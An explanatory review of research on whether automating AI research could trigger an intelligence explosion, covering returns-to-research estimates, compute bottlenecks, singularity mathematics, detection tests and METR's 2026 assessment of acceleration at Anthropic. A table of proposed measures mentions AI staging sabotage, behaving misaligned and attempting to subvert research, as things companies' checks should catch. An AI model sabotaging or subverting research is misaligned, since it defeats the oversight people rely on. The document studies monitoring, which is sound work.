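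The growth of software efficiency is just as uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from threefold a year for the first stage of training alone to tenfold a year for all software improvements together. The tenfold figure is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If research effort triples every year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 1, which implies steady exponential growth, and the highest gives an r of 2.1, which implies an explosion within months.

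A deeper problem is that some apparent software progress may depend on computing power, which grew very quickly over the same years. According to Gundlach and co-authors, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, training methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal at large scale but much less at small scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, improvements that are useful only on bigger machines would stop helping, and r would be lower than estimates from historical data.

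It is also unclear what A should measure. Running a model more efficiently gives more automated researchers, as the equation assumes. But existing estimates of r use training efficiency, which mainly gives better researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would hardly change the world. One brilliant researcher may do what no number of mediocre ones could, in which case the equation understates the feedback.

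The same few people wrote much of this literature. Parker Whitfill co-authored the estimates of r, the main study of computing bottlenecks and the paper with Cunningham, and Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors. They are candid about the weaknesses of their data, but agreement between their papers is not independent confirmation.

### A threshold for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, ask a slightly different question. They don't assume that AI has taken over all the research. They want to know whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to speed up without more people or more chips. That requires a product of three numbers to exceed 1:

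- the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, which they put at about 1;
- the gain in AI capability from better software, which is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, for every 2.7-fold rise in efficiency;
- the gain in research effort from each extra point of capability.

Nobody has measured the last of these, so they solved for it. A one-point improvement in AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's researchers about 15% more productive.

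Past progress seems to fall short of this. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI had almost no effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

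This reassuring result depends on the first number, which would be 2.1 instead of 1 with the tenfold estimate of software progress. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9%. That isn't a fair test either, because research effort has probably sped up too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration was "very loose", and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

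### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models. If a million automated researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

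Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which Nordhaus applied to capital and labour. Here it measures how easily researchers can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, and software progress explodes whenever r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Human researchers alone would then be enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

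The estimate of σ comes from how companies reacted as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use 2% more of it per employee. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. The result was 2.58, which would mean researchers and computing can easily replace each other.

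They then assumed that researchers need experiments about as large as the leading models, rather than just computing power. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ became −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing.

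Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, though too close to distinguish from it.

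The intermediate case, σ = 1, does not favor an explosion either. In that case, only the share of research spending that goes to people counts in the feedback loop. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which divides their estimates of r by three and brings all of them below 1.

One of Eth and Davidson's replies to the objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If an improved algorithm could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of researchers, and the shortage would disappear. This can't happen in Whitfill and Wu's second version, which assumes that experiments have to keep up with the best models. Those models benefit from the same efficiency gains, so the number of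 experiments at the frontier stays the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be to produce a useful result.

Small experiments can tell researchers something about large models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because a thousandfold increase in the number of useful experiments happens only once. The argument for relying on small experiments works if AI researchers keep getting better at drawing conclusions from them. They might also catch more mistakes before running an experiment, stop unpromising ones early, or move to methods that need little computing, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

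Eth and Davidson think these possibilities leave an explosion plausible, but they lowered their best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. The lower range seems a fair reading of the evidence, and the threshold falls well inside it.

A ceiling on research effort can also be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, slightly below the threshold, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. If researchers and computing have equal weight, the largest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives 32 for σ = 0.83, but only 4 for σ = 0.67 and 2 for σ = 0.5. A thirtyfold speed-up would cut a doubling time of 4.5 months to less than five days, at least until ideas became much harder to find. So a bottleneck that rules out a finite-time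 singularity could still allow an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, or it could limit the gain from fully automating research to a small speed-up. We can't tell which from the available estimates of σ.

### Help from the rest of the economy

Explosive growth could also come from software and other technologies improving each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips run more software. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, financial feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns, even if neither would be alone.

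A singularity may require little automation outside software. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

That result depends on how the model combines the work of machines and people. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck. Suppose machines do 10% of the work and their output rises a thousandfold. Under this formula, total output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about 2, and keeps rising as long as the machines improve. If every product instead needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, the 90% of the work done by people would keep total output from rising.

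The economists themselves believe that bottlenecks are important. With bottlenecks, each additional machine adds less, and growth slows unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This result is useful, but it replaces one unknown with another, because nobody knows how fast the remaining tasks will be automated.

Feedback loops can be strong enough for explosive growth without an explosion being near. The economists note that if the loops are only just strong enough, the explosion may take many decades to become visible. In the software model, too, the final date is more than 50 years away if r = 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

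### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the historical data will add little, so they propose three kinds of experiments that researchers should run instead.

To separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data and compare the results. If most of the improvement credited to software comes from better data, an intelligence explosion is less likely, because automated researchers might run out of good data to learn from. It would still be possible, since AI can also produce, filter and check data.

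A laboratory could assign computing budgets to research groups at random and compare how many useful improvements each group found. If the groups with small budgets did nearly as well, computing would be a weak bottleneck. Such an experiment would provide much better evidence than Whitfill and Wu's price data, in which wages, chips and model sizes all changed at once.

Researchers could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, automated researchers could make progress with small experiments. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

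Gundlach and co-authors' work, published in the same month as this proposal, is relevant to the third question. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as conclusive evidence that past improvements in algorithms favoured large models. They are less sure what would happen if computing power stopped growing. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build such models, and with a fixed number of chips they might seek and find different ones.

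The experiment with random budgets was still on Cunningham's list of missing data in September 2026. It would be expensive, because a company would have to withhold chips from good researchers for the sake of the experiment. The economists suggest using AI systems in place of the human researchers, which would be cheaper and closer to the situation the forecasts describe. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. If they expected little from doubling researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest that computing power is the bottleneck.

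## Whether a curve can show that an explosion has begun

Until a company runs those experiments, researchers can look for an explosion in the record of AI progress. Two papers from 2026 examine what people could learn from such a record even if nobody disputed the data. Ord asks which kinds of growth lead to a finite-time singularity, and whether anyone could recognize one partway through. Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer with every advantage could tell accelerating progress from steady progress.

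### Two curves that agree for ten years

Ord drops the assumption that growth follows a power law. In place of dA/dt = kA^p he writes

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any positive function. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time A needs to grow from its starting size A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these steps:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

with the integral running from A₀ to infinity. If the integral converges, meaning that it adds up to a finite number, the formula has a finite-time singularity. If it doesn't, A stays finite on every date, however fast it grows.

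For power laws, this means that any p above 1 leads to a final date. Ord points out that other formulas for superexponential growth may not. With f(A) = kA log A, the percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is superexponential. But the doubling times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum, so A never becomes infinite. It squares itself at regular intervals, a pattern called doubly exponential growth. So Felten was right to say, in his first post for Princeton CITP, that superexponential growth need not produce a literal singularity.

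Ord gives a case in which this law might hold. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one gains a little from the work of all the others, the output of each might rise with the logarithm of A. Kurzweil preferred the same law in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the law holds only under narrow conditions, and that growth would stop following it if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

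In the table, three quantities start at 2 and reach 4 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential, f = kA | Doubly exponential, f = kA log A | Hyperbolic, f = kA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 19 | 7.5 | 13 | 40 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 30 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 50 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

During the first ten years, the doubly exponential and hyperbolic quantities differ by at most 0.3%, which is too little for any measure of AI ability or economic output to detect. Ten years later, the hyperbolic quantity is infinite and the doubly exponential one is 16.

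Ord also gives an example in which some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Anyone who assumes a power law will take this for a hyperbola, on which the inverse of the growth rate falls by the same amount every month. The inverses of 20% and 30% are 5 and 3⅓, so the next would be 1⅔, which means growth of 60% in the fourth month and infinite growth in the fifth. But growth might instead continue to 40%, 50% and 60%. If these percentages are treated as continuous rates, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year and three-trillion-fold in two years, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date.

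A longer record helps less than one might hope, because the integral covers every size that A could ever reach, including sizes it has not reached yet. If the hyperbolic quantity in the table switches to exponential growth at 1,000, two weeks before its final date, it doubles every ten days from then on and never reaches a singularity. If the exponential quantity switches to hyperbolic growth at 1,000, after some ninety years of steady growth, it reaches a singularity 14 years later.

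Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from returns measured over a limited range without strong assumptions about the formula. This applies both to growth curves and to estimates of r, the returns to research. He still counts a measured growth exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. When the exponent is near 1, rough data can hardly settle the question.

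### How long each round takes

These equations treat self-improvement as continuous, as if each gain sped up research immediately. Ord compares the real process to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. The howl builds in steps, because the sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. The corresponding delay in AI research is the generation time, the time from one AI system to its improved successor, which can be months or years.

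Suppose every round takes three months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after 15 months. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time counted in three-month units, reaches infinity after three months. The version with rounds never reaches infinity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if rounds get shorter but have some minimum length, no matter how large the gains are.

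The doubling times in this example are 3, 1.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.3 months, which looks just like the approach to a singularity. But in Ord's analysis, whether there is a final date depends on the generation time, which a growth curve doesn't show.

He proves that growth in rounds has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold together. The lengths of all the rounds must add up to a finite time, and the gains must add up to infinity. A huge surplus on one condition can't make up for a small shortfall on the other. If the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ months and so on, their sum is infinite, and there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 months, which is only slightly less, there is a singularity even if that round adds just 1/n to A. (It would be a very tame one. The final date comes after about 100 months, and a month before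 it A would have gained only some 460 units.)

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it capable, so he expects the gains from rewriting them to run out quickly.

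Training delays could slow the acceleration even before any such minimum is reached. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, and notes that better software can shorten this. If efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time. If the pace of research would double after every five doublings of efficiency with instant training, it would double after every six with training time included, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. The delay is greater if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In a simple simulation that starts with a 100-day run, retraining increases the time to infinity from 5 months to 16.

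This doesn't conflict with Ord's theorem, because Forethought allows training runs to keep getting shorter, and its simulation retrains the model continuously instead of in rounds. The theorem also doesn't imply slow growth. In the model that Li and colleagues study, the value of A is eventually squared every 6.4 months, even with a fixed delay of three months.

If self-improvement takes off, Ord expects it to pass through several phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, research approaches machine speed, the generation time falls, and growth becomes superexponential. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again at a much faster pace, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. But Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him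 that July.

A record would reveal little about these phases in advance. Suppose, for example, that each round improves A by half. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, but no round can take less than a month. Without that minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. With it, the acceleration stops after a little over nine years, when A has grown about 17,000-fold and its doubling time has dropped from about 20 months to less than two. The first nine years of the curve don't show where the minimum lies.

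### Chess ratings on two scales

Whether progress is speeding up can depend on the units used to measure it. In the second of his posts for Princeton CITP, from January 2018, Felten used chess to argue against an explosion. His graph showed the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rising in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He read this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns, and asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence, I, grows at a speed proportional to log I, then after a time T it has grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line and not an explosion.

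Readers objected, as Ord later did, that the same record is exponential on another scale. Felten accepted in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that replacing a player's Elo rating with its exponential changes no prediction about who will win. The programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which on the exponential scale is growth of 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years.

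Felten nevertheless regards Elo as the natural measure. Chess officials adopted it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. That makes it a convenient scale for grading people, but it doesn't show that equal steps in rating are equal steps in intelligence, let alone in the ability to design machines. A reader, Sami Liedes, argued that we have only an ordering of players from weaker to stronger, so any numbers attached to it are arbitrary. Felten replied that other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But error rates have the same problem. Cutting errors from 20% to 10% is as large a step as cutting them from 2% to 1% if one counts halvings, but ten times as large if one counts percentage points.

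The choice also matters inside Felten's own model, where design skill, log I, determines the *amount* by which intelligence grows each year. In Bloom's model of the chip industry, research effort determines the *percentage* by which chips improve. If design skill also determined a percentage, the equation would be dI/dt = kI log I, which is Ord's doubly exponential law. The same diminishing returns that gave Felten almost linear growth would then give growth faster than any exponential. His example does refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the chess record can't support a forecast until someone establishes how much progress a given gain in skill produces.

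Felten also argues that Elo ratings have a maximum, because nobody can play better than perfectly. This argument applies equally to the exponential of Elo, which must have a maximum if Elo does. A program that makes a mistake on one move in a hundred, in games of fifty moves, plays about half its games without error. It would therefore score at least 25% against a perfect player, which puts it within about 200 points of the highest possible rating. Drawing on research by Ken Regan, Felten estimated that maximum at around 3600. The best programs were then rated 3400 to 3500, and he expected the ratings to flatten within a few years.

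A finite-time singularity would likewise appear on both scales, but superexponential growth need not. In Ord's monthly example, A grows as e^(0.05t²), which is superexponential, but its logarithm is 0.05t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. The acceleration on a graph may therefore come from its units. The date of a singularity would be the same on a logarithmic scale, but it depends on growth that has not happened yet.

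### A test with every advantage

Li and colleagues set these problems aside. They assume an agreed scale and a known formula, and they model software progress as separate ideas that arrive at random moments. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate if progress is steady, but if it is accelerating, each idea raises the rate of the next by a fixed factor. The observer sees every idea, knows the initial rate and the factor, and knows that any acceleration began with the first idea. After a preset number of ideas, the observer must decide once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

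The paper uses numbers from Chan and colleagues, including an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a growth exponent of 1.39. In the first case, every idea doubles the efficiency of AI software. Each idea then makes the next arrive 1.31 times as fast (2^0.39), so the average waits equal the doubling times in Chan's calculation. The observer needs nine ideas. On average, the ninth arrives after 17.3 months and the singularity after 19.0. This leaves only 1.7 months, about 9% of the expected total.

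Nine ideas would take about 40 months under steady progress, but that many are needed because the waits between them are very irregular. Even without acceleration, 39% of the waits are less than half the average, so a run of quick successes isn't unusual. The risk of a wrong decision is still 6.4% after eight ideas and falls to 3.3% after the ninth.

Smaller improvements give much earlier warning.

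| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time of the decision, months | Average time left, months | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

With many small ideas, unusually short and long waits between them largely cancel out. The evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of ideas, because each new idea arrives at a rate that is further from steady. If each idea speeds up research by an eighth as much, the observer needs about four times as many ideas, but they arrive about eight times as often, so the observer can decide in roughly half the time.

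Nobody knows which row is closest to AI research, which combines countless small adjustments with rare advances such as the transformer. Li and colleagues treat the size of an idea as a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. They also assume that ideas are independent, that none is a setback, that the growth exponent stays constant, and that chips and data never run short.

A real observer would lack most of the advantages that the test assumes. Not knowing the initial rate would probably raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the acceleration factor is also unknown, no fixed number of ideas is enough for every case, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily small. The test doesn't cover an acceleration that starts at an unknown time, and repeating it after every idea would produce too many false alarms. Even counting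 ideas is hard. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, and three of them had to be removed a day later because of a sign error.

Even if the observer detects the acceleration and knows all the parameters, the date remains uncertain, and the uncertainty stays a constant proportion of the time left. With doubling-sized ideas, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. So if a safety measure takes a year to introduce and must be ready in time with 95% probability, work on it must begin while the doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to begin before the first idea arrived.

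Uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of waits much further. When Li and colleagues let r vary over a range suggested by one of Chan's estimates, and kept only the cases in which an explosion is certain, the median wait was 17 months, but 15% of the waits were longer than five years and 7% were longer than ten. They present all these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts of AI.

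The limits in the table apply only to an observer whose sole evidence is the arrival times. Other evidence could come from asking researchers how they use AI, inspecting records of experiments, or looking at what is delaying the work.

### Watching the pace instead of the shape

Ord suggests that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Growth curves leave out this information, which bears directly on his theorem. A falling generation time would suggest that the feedback loop was tightening, and if it stopped falling, the reasons would show what was limiting the process. He would also check whether the growth exponent is rising or falling.

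He warns against taking comfort from the difficulty of reaching a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to test each advance and respond to it. On a semi-log plot, progress after the jump would still be a straight line, but steeper, so an alarm designed to detect continuing acceleration could fail to go off.

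Such a jump would be far easier to detect than a gradual acceleration. Li's test assumes that each idea produces one doubling and allows at most a 5% chance of error. Under the same rules, an observer choosing between the normal pace and one ten times as fast needs three ideas instead of nine. If the normal doubling time is 4.5 months, three ideas at the faster pace take about six weeks.

This favours alarms based on the speed of progress, such as a rule that a company must slow down or bring in outside reviewers when the doubling time falls below a set number of months. Nobody would have to decide which equation progress follows, or whether it has a final date, to apply such a rule. The doubling time would still depend on the chosen measure of ability, and it could also fall because a company had bought more chips or hired more people. To find out whether AI was responsible, an outside observer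 would need the company's records of how its research gets done.

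## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

Some of those records became available in 2026, when AI companies published figures about their own research and Anthropic let outside evaluators study its internal data to judge whether AI was already speeding up AI development. This is the most direct evidence on takeoff speed because it concerns the feedback loop itself, rather than a growth curve that the loop might eventually change.

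### Fourteen things to measure

Most published data show how well AI does on coding tests, which is weak evidence of how much it changes research in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures to fill this gap.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Whether people still add anything |
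| Staged sabotage by AI | Whether a company's checks would catch it |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How closely people need to watch AI |
| Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given result | The pace of software progress |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people feel, and on which teams |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much control people have handed over |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work AI has taken over, and how much checking people do |
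| Defects in AI's code and analyses | How many errors get past review |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for supervision is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people or helping some more than others |
| Division of computing between activities | Whether a company runs more AI for its own research |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
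| List of actions AI may take without approval | How independently AI works |

Only the fall in required computing tracks the pace of progress directly. Most of the other measures show how much AI does or how well people supervise it, and several can change for more than one reason. For example, computing's share of spending rises when machines replace researchers, but also when a company buys more chips. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together, and suggest that companies give the most sensitive ones to auditors or governments in confidence.

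### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon graph, came closest to seeing such a set of records. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) publicly summarizes 11 weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training, computing power and staffing, and its own forecasts and analyses of AI's effect. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It had to ask for each item, Anthropic refused a few requests, and METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

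METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates, so at an acceleration of 2, a company makes two years' worth of its old progress in one. In a hypothetical example, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold a year without AI. It is growing about 3.2 times as fast as before (log 9/log 2), but AI accounts for only a factor of 2 (log 9/log 3). METR could measure Anthropic's past and present growth, but it had to guess how fast the company would be progressing without AI.

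Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They were less sure about tasks with vaguer goals. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

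The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. As with Felten's chess ratings, a change of slope depends partly on how the makers of the index space the points.

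The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

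METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice its old pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain the change. METR says AI still mainly helps people. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

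METR also found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would matter to the dispute over computing power, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also dropped an agreed check on how it divides its computing power. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgment more than they should have to. An outsider can confirm from the public data that the index probably sped up, by an amount between very little and almost threefold. Settling on a figure near 2, and crediting most of the speedup to AI, requires trusting people who saw the rest of the evidence.

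### Anthropic's threshold

The figure of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at that level. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI instead of from computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

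Anthropic moved towards the same position in stages. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of 2. The private version gave this estimate with less certainty, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

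On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic did this without accepting METR's measurement, which its policy allows because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

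### Forty-five times the code

Anthropic's own figures look much larger than a doubling. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) describes a securities filing in which the company said daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

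These figures measure activity rather than the speed of research. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps bring it near full automation by the end of that year. But the trend covers only a few months, and the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to automate.

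OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that goes to AI coding also measures activity. Counting how many days of work AI agents do for each day of human work would have the same weakness. A company can set ten agents on one problem and keep the best answer, or use them on problems that nobody would have paid a person to solve.

Two calculations by METR researchers help connect code with progress. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa started from an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times as much code. He again used the Cobb-Douglas formula. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half never becomes a strict bottleneck, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Cotra calculated how much research labour would have to increase for overall progress to double. Training compute contributes part of that progress and hasn't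 sped up, so software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain. Software progress depends on both experiments and researchers. If both count equally, the increase in research labour must be the square of the increase in software progress, or about 4 to 9 times.

The table combines the two calculations, starting from 45 times as much code. The right-hand column gives more weight to other inputs by assuming that programming was 30% of the job and that researchers contribute one-third of software progress, close to the share of spending that Ho and Whitfill used.

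| | Equal weights | More weight on other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 45 times | 45 times |
| Research labour | 6.7 times | 3.1 times |
| Pace of software progress | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall pace, if software was half to two-thirds of past progress | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each step because something else hasn't sped up. A 45-fold increase in code is therefore compatible with METR's doubling, but also with a pace only 25% faster than before. The left-hand column ends so close to 2 partly by luck, since nobody has measured the weights.

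The first row is also generous because it treats every line of code as equally useful. A commenter on Kwa's note suggested that a company might test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Kwa replies to a related worry, that the rest of the job might be a strict bottleneck. If research needed programming and other work in fixed proportions, people could at most spend all their time on the other half of the job, even if writing code took no time, and the amount of useful code would at most double. An eightfold rise seems to rule this out, unless much of the new code is of little use. Other METR staff disagree with his conclusion, and the code count supports their caution. If Anthropic used the same baseline both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, and nothing in the index suggests a change that large.

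### Can AI choose what to try?

Once AI writes most of the code, the pace of AI research depends more on which experiments researchers run and what they conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models make these decisions on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill couldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

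This result counts against the view that a shortage of chips will stop automated researchers, because these researchers could learn more from each experiment. A doubling every three months is a factor of 16 a year, far faster than OpenAI's computing power grew up to 2025. But the result comes from eight tasks small enough for a test, so it doesn't show whether the same skill works on experiments the size of a leading model, where the shortage would be worst.

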